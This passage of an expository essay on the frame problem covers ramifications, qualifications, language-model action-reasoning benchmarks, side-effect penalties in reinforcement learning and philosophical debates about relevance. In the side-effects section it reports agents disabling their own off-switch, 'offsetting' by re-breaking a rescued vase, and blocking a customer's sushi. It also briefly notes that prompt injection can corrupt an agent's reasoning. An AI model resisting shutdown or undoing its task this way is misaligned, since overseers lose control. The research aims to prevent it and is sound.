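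His solution is to add statements of what causes what, for example that closing switch 1 causes the lamp to come on, provided switch 2 is closed. The program then works out the result of an action in stages:

1. It applies the direct effects, treats the result as provisional and keeps a record of the effects so far.
2. It looks for a causal statement whose cause is in the record, whose condition is true and whose effect has not yet happened.
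3. It applies that effect, adds it to the record and repeats the search until the state violates none of the general rules.

In the circuit, the direct effect is that switch 1 closes. The statement about the lamp then applies, so the lamp comes on and the general rule is true again. There is no statement that an unlit lamp opens a switch, so switch 2 stays closed.

The record matters because the same provisional state can require different outcomes. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they cannot both be closed. Closing either switch while the other is closed produces the same provisional state, with both closed. The switch that was already closed should then spring open, and which one that is depends on which switch the agent has just closed.

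In the snack example, the causal statement is that moving an object moves whatever rests on it, so carrying the plate to the table also moves the turkey. The bare rule would also have allowed picking up the turkey to move the plate, but the causal statement does not.

Thielscher also gives a procedure for deriving causal statements from general rules, but the designer must first specify which fluents can influence which others, for example that switches can influence lamps but not the reverse.

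With such statements, R1 could have predicted what would happen to the bomb. It would still have derived every consequence for which it had a statement, including any about the noise of the wheels.

### The unmentioned bridge and the leaking boat

An action has its usual effects only under the right conditions. Pulling the wagon won't move it if it is chained to the wall. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to succeed. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates this with a traveller who wants to cross a river in a rowboat. The traveller needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can think of more requirements, and adding them makes a rule for using the boat almost impossible to apply.

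McCarthy then considers a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two people. If the missionaries are ever outnumbered on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. The computer scientist Saul Amarel had reduced each state of the puzzle to three digits, which give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331. If one missionary and one cannibal row across, it moves to 220. Eleven crossings lead to 000, with everyone on the far bank.

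McCarthy imagines a "dunce" who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle mentions no bridge, but as the dunce points out, it doesn't rule one out either. When the questioner excludes bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. The questioner gives up and explains the official solution, but the dunce objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

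The bridge would provide a way across that the puzzle does not mention, and the leak would obstruct the official solution. The puzzle rules out neither, so Amarel's three-digit representation does not follow from it in classical logic, even if the program also has ordinary knowledge about boats.

Listing more conditions would not solve the problem. Many of the conditions are absences, such as there being no sea monsters in the river, and there is no limit to the things that could be present and get in the way. The conditions on the list also raise further questions, such as whether an oar that looks unbroken has a crack under the paint. The agent would have to establish each added condition before using the rule, and if it had to prove them all, it would never start to cross.

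McCarthy's answer is circumscription. The program is told that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and it assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If it instead assumed that no object exists unless the puzzle mentions it, it would rule out a bridge, but also the oars. McCarthy avoids this by treating a lack of oars as one of the obstacles. His approach requires an odd new category of thing, "something wrong with the boat". He defends the category by arguing that ordinary language has it too, and challenges sceptics to find another way to say that the boat has something wrong with it besides a leak.

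He also considers whether a program could treat bridges as improbable. He thinks not, because people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they even think of sea monsters, let alone estimate how likely they are.

Circumscription makes the rule usable even though the list of conditions remains incomplete. If someone mentions a leak, the program withdraws its conclusion, and the designer can add new kinds of obstacle without rewriting the rule. But the method doesn't make the program inspect the boat, and the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a puzzle, convention guarantees that the stated facts are the only relevant ones. At a real river, McCarthy would treat the result as a hypothesis, and he suggests that a cautious program might look for more facts before it acts.

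An agent should also be able to work out what happens when one of an action's preconditions fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the standard treatments unsatisfactory because they only withhold any guarantee about the action's effects. They do not distinguish actions that nobody can attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, from actions that a person can attempt but should expect to fail at, such as withdrawing more money than an account holds.

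Ramifications and qualifications can be hard to tell apart. Two crates cannot occupy the same space. If a robot pushes one crate against another, the second may slide away, which is an indirect effect, or it may block the push, which is a failed precondition. The rule about crates is true in both cases, so the robot needs other facts to predict the outcome, such as the weight of the second crate and whether there is a wall behind it.

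### Updating a state one action at a time

Thielscher and McCarthy had in mind programs whose designers write the rules in logic. A language model learns a great deal about plates and boats by learning to predict text from a very large collection, without anyone writing axioms. Researchers have tested how well such models track the effects of actions described in English.

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) draws its questions from eight standard planning domains, with sequences of up to 19 actions. Some questions include added rules about indirect effects. In the blocks domain, for example, a block is clear if no other block is on top of it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. Lifting one block can therefore make the block beneath it clear, and so stable. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered none of the open-ended questions with such rules correctly, and o1-preview, an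 early model trained to reason at length before answering, got 18.4% right. That figure is rough, because the standard errors imply that it represents seven questions out of 38. Handa and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the public versions of these domains, which lack the added rules.

On questions without added rules, the models handled direct effects about equally well regardless of sequence length. With longer sequences, they did worse on facts that no action changes, such as which locations have a path between them.

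Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, split the task into small steps. Their method uses a language model throughout, with no separate logic program:

- Preprocessing: the model extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question from the text.
- Progression: the model handles each action in a separate call. It receives the current state, one action and an English description of what each action requires and does. It checks whether the action is possible, then writes out the new state of every object.
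- Querying: the model compares the final state with the question and answers it.

Wu and Liu tested ProRAC on three benchmarks with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. On TRAC, which has problems about stacking blocks with at most five actions, all three models scored 100% on every task. Without ProRAC, GPT-4o-mini scored at most 84% when judging whether actions were possible.

ProRAC usually helped on ActionReasoningBench, which has longer sequences. The table compares some of ProRAC's scores with those of the same model given the question directly.

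| Model | Domain | Task | Direct question | ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Depots (moving crates) | describe the whole state | 73.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | Satellite | judge which actions are possible | 75.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mystery (vehicles and fuel) | give an action's effects | 52.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Visitall (moving between locations) | describe the whole state | 80.0% | 53.3% |
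| GPT-4o-mini | Grippers (carrying balls) | give an action's effects | 84.6% | 59.6% |

Two worked examples in the prompt were enough for DeepSeek-V3 to reach 91.3% on the Mystery task without ProRAC. On the third benchmark, ACPBench, the models did well on most tasks without help, and ProRAC sometimes lowered their scores when they had to judge whether a sequence of actions was valid and reached its goal.

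Wu and Liu suggest that Visitall is difficult because its initial state lists every connection between locations. This fits the design of ProRAC, in which the model writes out the whole state after each action. A long list of permanent facts gives the model many chances to omit one. STRIPS avoids this risk by copying unchanged formulae mechanically.

Wu and Liu also corrected the mistakes they found in ActionReasoningBench's own answers, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Handa and colleagues.

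Wu and Liu reviewed the wrong answers from ProRAC and the other methods and found that most types of error corresponded to the classic problems. Sometimes an object that had nothing to do with the action changed its state, or an object that should have changed did not. They relate these errors to the frame problem. Sometimes the model missed a ramification. After moving a block from the top of another to the table, it recorded that the moved block was clear but not that the block underneath was now clear too. They connect errors about preconditions with the qualification problem. The model either failed to recognize that an action's conditions held or added conditions of its own, which GPT-4o-mini did especially often. They also found errors in the preprocessing step, where the model might record that a crate was on a pallet but not that the pallet was therefore not clear.

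The parallel with the qualification problem is weaker than the other two. The descriptions of these artificial domains include every precondition, so a model that departs from the list has misread its instructions. McCarthy's dunce spoils a river-crossing puzzle by adding conditions, though it would be prudent to consider some of them when crossing a real river.

These experiments used models from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But an early mistake can still carry through to the answer, because each step of the method starts from the state that the previous one produced.

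### Giving an agent a reason to avoid side effects

An agent can predict a side effect and still have no reason to avoid it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward that its designers define. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the agent loses no reward by breaking a vase on the way. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) quote a warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that an objective about one part of the environment can amount to indifference about the rest, so the agent might cause major disruption for a tiny gain.

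The designers could add separate penalties for breaking vases, scratching the floor and frightening the cat, but they would need one for each thing the agent should leave alone, which is the same difficulty that frame axioms raise. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, note the connection with the frame problem and look for a general penalty that needs no such list. This penalty resembles the law of inertia restated as a preference that the agent leave things as they are unless its task gives it a good reason to change them.

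A ban on all irreversible changes would be too strict, since nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the agent's action, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that deviation. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the agent would save by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette.

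Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, depends on which states the agent could still bring about. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s. In the simplest version, in a world without chance, it is 1 if the agent can get from s to x in any number of steps, and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. The deviation is the average loss of reachability:

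d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum Σ runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of possible states. A state adds to the penalty only if the agent could reach it more easily from the baseline than from the current state. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents gains in reachability from canceling out losses.

For example, an agent on a grid with two rows and three columns starts in the top left square and has to reach the top right, with a vase in the square between them. The direct route takes two moves and breaks the vase. The detour through the bottom row takes four.

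While the vase is intact, the agent can be in any of the other five squares. Once the vase is broken, the agent can be in any of the six, so there are 11 possible states. The agent can reach all 11 until it breaks the vase, and after that only the six in which the vase is broken. It has lost five states, so d is 5/11, or about 0.45.

Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 points and each move subtracts 1. Before any penalty, the direct route scores 8 and the detour scores 6. The formula doesn't mention vases, but if it penalizes the agent once for breaking the vase, the detour scores higher whenever β × 5/11 is more than 2, which means a β above 4.4.

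Averaging over all states makes the penalty grow with the damage. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, would give the same penalty for a hundred broken vases as for one.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures on a grid where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the right, the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simpler measure therefore treats the two pushes alike, so the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, the agent learned to push the box to the right.

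### Choosing a baseline

The penalty also depends on the baseline. The agent's starting state, an obvious choice, works badly when the world changes by itself. In another of the test grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state. With relative reachability and this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

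The baseline can instead be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The agent then leaves the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But in another grid, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to where it would break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With the discounted version of relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

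A variant of a baseline proposed by Turner and colleagues avoids both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent receives the penalty for a change when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later.

In its basic form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole when the states are compared. When it breaks later, the comparison shows no difference, because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that later step. Delayed effects can be detected by simulating the future from both the state after the action and the state after inaction, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and comparing the results.

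Turner and colleagues' own penalty, attainable utility preservation, replaces the reachability of states with the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to earn for goal i after taking action a, or after doing nothing (∅), in state s. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. The goals need not resemble what the designers care about. In the experiments, the program generated them at random, and as few as five were enough.

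Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue its goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In experiments that used doing nothing from the start as the baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents disabled the switch under several penalties that covered only losses.

Even when the penalty includes gains, it can be much too small if an action's effect is delayed. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only other goal is to stay on. An agent that does nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it now incurs a penalty of only 1. If the formula compared disabling the switch with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor, or 250 for the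 experiments' value of 0.996. The version of the agent that did not simulate ahead failed this test.

Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for judging side effects in some settings. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so it is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, which is no worse than a crash. Following the road would be a better baseline, but an equivalent is hard to define for tasks in general.

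The exact calculation is also impractical outside small grids, because it requires working out how reachable each state is from every other. The vase example has 11 states and 121 pairs. A world with 50 fluents, each either true or false, has about a million billion states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states and giving more weight to those people value.

With the formula, the designer doesn't have to list everything to preserve, but still has to choose the fluents. If the description of the room has no fluent for the vase, breaking it makes no state unreachable and incurs no penalty. The experiments also relied on a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. An agent in the real world would have to predict this itself, and the penalty would not cover side effects it failed to foresee.

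### Side effects in recent work

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replace the values of the other goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. They also adjust the penalty's weight as the agent works. Their method does not require computing the best possible result for each goal and, unlike the original, gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

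According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for unrequested changes when evaluating language-model agents. The paper instead compares ways of training agents on negative examples. None of the trained versions learned to ask before acting when a new task involved an ambiguous contact.

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has the agent generate a diagram of the causes and effects involved in its decision and use it to anticipate harmful outcomes. Thielscher's method also relies on explicit statements of cause and effect, but there the designer has to specify what can influence what, whereas here the language model uses its existing knowledge. The diagrams made agents safer in a range of tasks. They are less useful in domains where the model has little knowledge, and malicious instructions hidden in the material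 the agent reads can cause it to generate a wrong diagram.

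## The relevance problem: deciding what to consider

A causal statement about wagons lets R1 predict that the bomb will come out with the battery, but only if R1 consults that statement before it acts. An agent that knows a great many such things has to pick out the few that matter to its present task. Several philosophers have doubted that an agent can do this if all it has to go on is stored sentences and rules. Combined, the points made by Fodor, Dennett and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus form the following argument:

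1. Anything an agent knows may bear on what it should do.
2. The agent cannot examine everything it knows in the time it has.
3. It must therefore select, and which facts are worth selecting depends on the context.
4. To recognise the context, the agent must already have judged which features of its surroundings matter.
5. So no set of stored rules can settle what the agent should consider.

The three philosophers drew different conclusions from these difficulties. Fodor despaired of explaining higher thought as computation, and Dreyfus thought that AI had started from a false picture of the mind. Dennett thought that AI deserved credit for discovering a problem that everybody has.

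### Why any fact might matter

In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), Fodor asks which mental processes can ignore most of what a person knows. His first example is the blink reflex. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink even if you are certain that the friend would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to that belief. Vision is more sophisticated, since it infers the layout of a scene from the light reaching the eye, but it too ignores much of what the viewer knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer learns that they are the same length.

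Fodor calls such processes encapsulated. Each works like a special-purpose computer with its own database, and nothing the person knows outside that database can affect the result. Encapsulation makes perception fast and stops people from seeing whatever they hope to see. It also keeps the relevance problem small, since a process with a small enough database can search all of it.

Planning is unencapsulated, meaning that nobody can say in advance which beliefs it will draw on. A chess player's next move depends on the position, but also on whether the player is trying to win and on what the player thinks the opponent believes. Even reading a sentence can require unexpected knowledge. Gryz borrows a pair of examples from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which the police refuse some students a permit to demonstrate "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution".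 The grammar is the same in both, so the reader has to know something about police and students to tell who "they" are.

Fodor thinks everyday thought resembles scientific discovery in this respect. Before Newton, few people would have expected a falling apple to be relevant to the Moon's orbit.

It is hard to deny that any fact may matter in some situation. Even the colour of the walls, on which R1D1 wasted its time, would matter if the robot knew that red walls mark rooms with a tripwire across the door. This is a problem for a designer who wants to exclude some facts permanently. But it does not follow that many facts matter in any one situation, and R1 needed only one. A designer can still hope to find a short list of relevant facts for each situation.

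Critics have also attacked the comparison with science. Pinker (2005), in *So how does the mind work*, objects that Fodor measures individual minds against what the scientific community achieved over millennia, so the gap between common sense and computer models may be an illusion. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016) defends a modified form of the comparison. Pinker seems right that this standard is too high, since making a sandwich doesn't require finding a connection as remote as Newton's. But Fodor's problem does not depend on the comparison, because clues relevant to even an everyday plan can come from many places. Dennett would have changed his plan if he had heard that the turkey was poisoned, and a news report, a smell or a sick cat could have suggested that it was.

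### Fast retrieval from a large store

Checking every fact an agent knows would take too long. Suppose it knows a trillion facts, the low end of Dennett's estimate for a person, and can check a billion a second. Checking them all once would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is too long if a bomb in the next room is about to go off. Facts also matter in combination. For example, it matters that the bomb is on the wagon because the wagon is about to move. A trillion facts form about 5 × 10²³ pairs, and checking them at the same speed would take about 16 million years.

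Search engines seem to show that an agent can have access to everything it knows and still act in time. A search engine builds an index in advance that lists the pages containing each word, so it can answer a query by comparing the lists for the words in it rather than reading the whole web. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "banana" and "mandolin", for which a search engine finds every page that mentions both, among several billion, in a fraction of a second.

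The reply is that an index can return whatever the agent knows about bananas and mandolins, but the agent must first work out that these, out of everything it knows about, are relevant to its task.

How serious this is depends on where the query can come from. R1's plan mentions the wagon, so the robot could have looked up "wagon" and retrieved the fact that the bomb was on it, probably along with the wagon's colour and number of wheels. R1D1 could have worked through a list that short before the explosion. In this case the query comes from the plan itself, so the reply is much weaker.

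Gryz describes a harder case, in which the temperature outside the room is −100 °C, so the cold would freeze the bomb and the robot could safely pull out the wagon. The plan doesn't mention temperature, so the robot wouldn't find it by looking up the words in the plan. It could follow links from the bomb to things that disable bombs, and from there to cold, but the number of facts grows at every step. If each fact has 20 links, three steps lead to 8,000 facts, and the robot still needs a way to tell which to pursue.

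### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

Which facts a robot should consider when it acts depends on its task. A robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard to make tea should notice that it can now fill the cup from the pot. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it should notice the patch of shelf where the cup stood. A designer might therefore write separate rules for each task, listing what to consider, but the robot then has to recognise which situation it is in.

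Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, argued that this only moves the difficulty. Gryz illustrates the point with a picture of a face, in which two dots count as eyes only for a viewer who has already recognised the face. Similarly, the robot might have a rule that a boiling kettle and a visitor at the table mean tea, but the rule works in a home and fails in a shop where somebody is demonstrating kettles. To tell a home from a shop, the robot has to pick out other features, whose significance also depends on a wider setting, so the AI worker faces what Dreyfus called "a regress of contexts".

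The regress follows only if an agent must recognise each context by features it has already judged relevant in a wider one. An agent might instead respond directly to a few cues, either by design or through learning. McCarthy made a comparable point about a different regress. In a dialogue by Douglas Hofstadter, a tortoise keeps asking Achilles to justify a basic rule of logic, then to justify the justification. McCarthy thought Achilles should have replied that he uses the rule because he is built to, whatever its justification. Similarly, a robot could start making tea when the kettle whistles, without first establishing that whistles are relevant.

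Fodor found a similar regress in rules of thumb. An agent with many rules has to decide which one to use, and before that, how to decide. The same answer is available, because a feature of the task can trigger a rule without the agent choosing it.

A robot that relies on cues like this will sometimes misread its situation and make tea in the shop. Dreyfus's argument shows that an agent cannot fully justify its reading of a situation, but it does not show that agents cannot read situations at all. The agent simply has no guarantee that its cues fit. This matters little in chess, because the designers know in advance everything that can bear on a game. But people deal with an open-ended and changing range of contexts, so a designer who supplies cues one by one will always miss some.

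### Rules about relevance

R2D1's designers gave it a way to mark implications as relevant or irrelevant, but it was still applying this method when the bomb exploded. Minsky had explained in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) why axioms about relevance do not help a program that works by proving theorems. In classical logic, adding an axiom can permit new conclusions but never removes old ones. Suppose the designers add an axiom that the colour of the walls is irrelevant to pulling out the wagon. R1D1 can still prove that the walls will stay the same colour, and it can now also prove that their colour is irrelevant, and that either their colour is irrelevant or the Moon is made of cheese. A program with enough axioms to derive what it needs will also derive far too many conclusions it does not need.

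Non-monotonic logic does not solve the relevance problem. It lets a program withdraw a conclusion only when a new premise casts doubt on it, and the conclusion that the walls will keep their colour is useless rather than doubtful. Non-monotonic logic also adds work, because before a program applies a default it has to establish that nothing else it accepts contradicts the result.

A designer can get around Minsky's objection by building relevance into the procedure that chooses the next inference, instead of stating it in sentences. If R1D1's procedure had tried facts about objects on the wagon before facts about the walls, the robot would have found the bomb in time. But the designers would then have decided beforehand what matters, and the procedure can fail in situations they didn't foresee. McCarthy noticed a similar problem in the programs of 1985. When they worked, it was because somebody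 had debugged their collections of facts. Adding another true fact could make a program that had drawn only true conclusions start drawing false ones.

Supplying more knowledge does not help either. The CYC project, which began in Texas in 1984, aimed to enter about 100 million common-sense assertions by hand, such as that water flows downhill and that nobody can walk through a closed door. According to Gryz, as many as 30 people entered data at once, but after six years they had entered only a little over a million assertions, and at that rate the work would have taken nearly 600 years. He adds that even a finished database would be useless without a mechanism for applying its contents to real problems.

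Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, objects to rules for a different reason. People know to bring a gift when a colleague invites them to dinner. The invitation may come in conversation, by email or by post, in any number of phrasings, and the gift could be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The invitations have only their meaning in common, but a computer responds only to the form of its symbols, so Miracchi concludes that formal rules can stand in for meaning only in restricted circumstances. This conclusion now looks too strong, because language models recognise an invitation in almost any wording. Nobody wrote them a rule for doing so, however, so their success gives little reason to think that a designer could write such rules by hand.

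### How well people do

People plan well enough to make snacks and move pianos. Either they do something other than apply stored rules, or the argument sets the standard too high. McDermott pointed out that people miss consequences too. A chess novice can have all the information needed to see that a move loses the queen, and still play it. If people make such mistakes, a robot shouldn't have to consider everything relevant to count as intelligent.

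Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, challenge Fodor's idea of rationality. Fodor considers encapsulated processes irrational because they neglect some relevant evidence, while rational processes use all the relevant evidence available. Sperber and Wilson ask you to imagine choosing a main course for Granny. You settle on osso bucco, a veal dish, because you remember that she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant known for it, and has complained about always getting kedgeree. This is reasonable, but you know far more about her tastes than you considered. For instance, you did not think of the time she said that good veal was impossible to find any more.

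They also ask why the demand should stop at a person's own memory, since libraries and other people are also sources of relevant evidence that anyone can consult. Anyone who considered all of it before forming a belief would form very few beliefs. Deise (2008) objects on similar grounds that Fodor's argument rests on a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy.

Human limits explain why people consider only some of what they know, which answers the demand for completeness. But Fodor can still reasonably ask how people select what to consider and why what they select is so often useful, since human limits do not explain either.

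Sperber and Wilson define information as more relevant the more it changes a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose a lottery has prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. The message that you have won $500 is more relevant than the message that you have won one of the three prizes, because you learn more from it with no extra effort. A third message might state that exactly one of two claims is true: that you have not won $500, or that the square root of 2,207 is not 49. Since 49 squared is 2,401, the second claim is true, so the first is false and you have won $500. This message is less relevant than the plain one because you have to work harder to learn the same thing.

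A mind cannot calculate relevance for every combination of facts, because the effort would outweigh the gain. Sperber and Wilson suggest that it follows the path of least effort, attending to whatever is easiest to notice and interpreting it with whatever comes most readily to mind. This can work because evolution and learning have shaped what people notice and remember. People notice moving objects more than still ones and faces more than feet, and the sight of a snake brings to mind what they know about snakes.

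*A case for the Cognitive principle of relevance* asks how a mind could know which of two inferences will have the greater effect before it has drawn them. Sperber and Wilson answer that it doesn't need to know, because it can put more effort into a line of thought while the results are improving and less when they diminish. They accept that such a mind will give up some promising lines too early.

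Chiappe and Kukla (1996) raised a more damaging objection in *Context selection and the frame problem*. Sperber and Wilson assume that memory stores related facts in chunks, so that recalling one brings up the others, but they say little about what each chunk contains. They could therefore adjust the chunks to match whatever a person recalls. Sperber and Wilson concede that they have no theory of memory of their own, though they think that memory experiments could test particular predictions. This leaves most of the problem unsolved for anyone building a robot. A new robot has no evolved memory, so its designers have to organise one for it or find a way for it to learn.

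Samuels (2010), in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, argues that critics of computational psychology have conflated several problems. Some arise only if we assume implausibly great human abilities. The demand that an agent consider everything relevant seems to be one of these. Others depend on implausible ideas about what a computational account of reasoning must claim, perhaps including the idea that a fast process must have a small database. The rest are hard research problems for every account of the mind, whether or not it treats thinking as computation.

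Some philosophers go further and say that people avoid the grander problem without solving it. People making a snack don't know that they have considered everything relevant, and they don't try to find out. Scientists come closest to trying, but teams of them spend years on it and still miss things. In everyday life, people get by because they have organised what they know, mostly without realising it, so that useful things tend to come to mind. Similarly, a cook who keeps the salt beside the stove can find it without searching the kitchen or needing a theory of which of its contents are relevant to soup.

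On this view, we need to explain how memory achieves a similar arrangement. This question is more manageable than Fodor's, but it is still hard because the cook's kitchen would not suit someone mending a bicycle, while the same person's memory serves for both tasks.

### Fridgeons and grue

Fodor questioned the assumption that makes the law of inertia seem reasonable, which is that most actions leave most things unchanged. Some actions, such as setting off a bomb, change a great deal. His stranger example is the fridgeon. A particle is a fridgeon at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time, so when he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon.

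Suppose an agent describes the world with 50 fluents, one of which is whether the fridge is on. Switching the fridge off changes one fluent in 50. Now add 1,000 fluents, each recording whether a given particle is a fridgeon. The same action now changes 1,001 fluents out of 1,050, or about 95%, although what happens in the kitchen is the same.

Logic can handle this with one formula, stating that particles are fridgeons exactly when the fridge is on. The formula covers all 1,000 particles, and a program can work out whether any given particle is a fridgeon when needed. Fridgeons therefore do not reopen the logical frame problem. They show that the law of inertia is a good default only for a suitable choice of fluents, which the designer has to make without help from the law.

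In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a similar point about learning from experience. His word "grue" applies to green things before a certain time t and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before t was green and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds after t.

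The assumption of inertia has the same problem. An emerald that is green just before t is also grue at that moment. If it stays green, it will be green after t, but if it stays grue, it will be blue. A program that represents both properties as fluents and assumes by default that fluents persist can therefore reach two incompatible predictions. As in the Yale shooting problem, nothing in the logic favors the sensible one.

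Gryz thinks Fodor's puzzle comes down to relevance. Location is a natural property, and elementary particles change their locations more often than Fodor switches his fridge on or off, but people ignore this because it has no bearing on everyday actions. Sperber and Wilson give a similar explanation of why nobody thinks about fridgeons. Nothing further follows from inferring that a particle is a fridgeon, whereas if you learn that some food is in the fridge, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and these conclusions have consequences of their own.

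Having many consequences is not enough, since astrological concepts have plenty. Sperber and Wilson add that cognition mostly relies on roughly true theories, which give people some control over their surroundings. A designer could choose fluents on this basis, but would already need to know a lot about how the world works.

### Whether it is the problem of induction

Goodman's puzzle concerns induction, the inference from what people have observed to what they have not. The philosopher James Fetzer (1991) argued that the frame problem is a special case of the old problem of justifying induction, because both require a justification for drawing some inferences about the future rather than others. Fodor had also called the frame problem "just the problem of nondemonstrative inference", meaning inference whose premises do not guarantee its conclusion. He thought the problem was "too important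 to leave it to the hackers".

Hayes replied that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", and in 1991 he also disputed Fetzer's claim. The original problem supports his view. McCarthy and Hayes had no doubt that a person who looks up a telephone number still has a telephone afterwards. They wanted a short way to state this, and a justification of induction would not have removed any frame axioms. Fetzer has a better case about the law of inertia, which is a claim about how the world usually behaves and therefore needs evidence.

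Dennett denied that even the wide frame problem is just the problem of induction. He imagined an agent that had solved all its inductive problems and gave every outcome the right probability. The agent could still fail to think of the outcome that mattered in time. A robot might also fail in the opposite way, by thinking of the bomb at once but wrongly believing that bombs slide off moving wagons.

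The two problems overlap when an agent learns from experience which facts tend to matter. The agent is then making an inductive inference about relevance, and what it has learned in one setting may mislead it in another.

### Designs that remain open

The argument is strongest against a machine like R2D1. Better rules would not have saved it, because it would have needed time to apply them to every implication. The argument also counts against using any fixed list of facts to ignore, if the agent will meet situations its designers did not foresee.

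Rules are still adequate where engineers can say in advance what may matter. The RCS Advisor, for example, dealt with a single system on the Space Shuttle, and its programmers could describe that system's switches and wiring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, researchers who only want to design better and more useful programs do not need to answer Fodor or Dreyfus.

The conclusion that no computer could plan as people do depends on a further assumption, Fodor's view that computation over sentence-like symbols was the only plausible theory of thinking. Without it, other designs remain open. A neural network, for example, stores its knowledge in the strengths of the connections between many simple units, so it has no list of sentences to go through. Some philosophers maintain that the frame problem arises for networks too, and a network certainly has to apply the right knowledge somehow.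 Despite those doubts about formal rules, Miracchi is optimistic that engineers will solve the problem by studying how a system's computation, body and environment work together.

Like people, an agent of any of these kinds could act well without first proving that it had considered everything relevant, but it would then have no general way to tell whether it had left something out. R1, for example, had no sign that it had overlooked anything as it pulled the wagon out of the room. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, the outstanding philosophical question is how a robot could ever determine that it had revised all the beliefs that its action affects.

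## Cognitive wheels: designs unlike anything in a living mind

Dennett explained the term "cognitive wheel" by analogy with ordinary wheels. Wheels are a triumph of technology, yet no reptile, bird or mammal has them, even though retractable wheels would seem to make good landing gear for some birds.

The main obstacle to an animal with wheels is probably the joint between wheel and axle, because living tissue needs supplies and it is hard to run a blood vessel into something that keeps turning. Dennett imagines a wheel that grows without turning, then hardens and comes loose, as antlers do, but stays on a lubricated axle. The animal could only coast on such a wheel. He concludes that it would be foolhardy to call wheels biologically impossible, but that they are "very distant and unlikely solutions" to the problems animals face. He also admits exceptions, such as tumbleweeds, which roll,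 and some bacteria, which swim by rotating stiff, corkscrew-shaped tails that have microscopic motors and bearings.

By analogy with the wheel, a cognitive wheel is any design proposal in cognitive theory that is "profoundly unbiological", however well it works as technology. It may concern anything from what a system needs to know to how its neurons connect. Strictly, the term applies to theories of thinking and not to machines as such, so a pocket calculator is a cognitive wheel only if someone offers it as a theory of how people do arithmetic.

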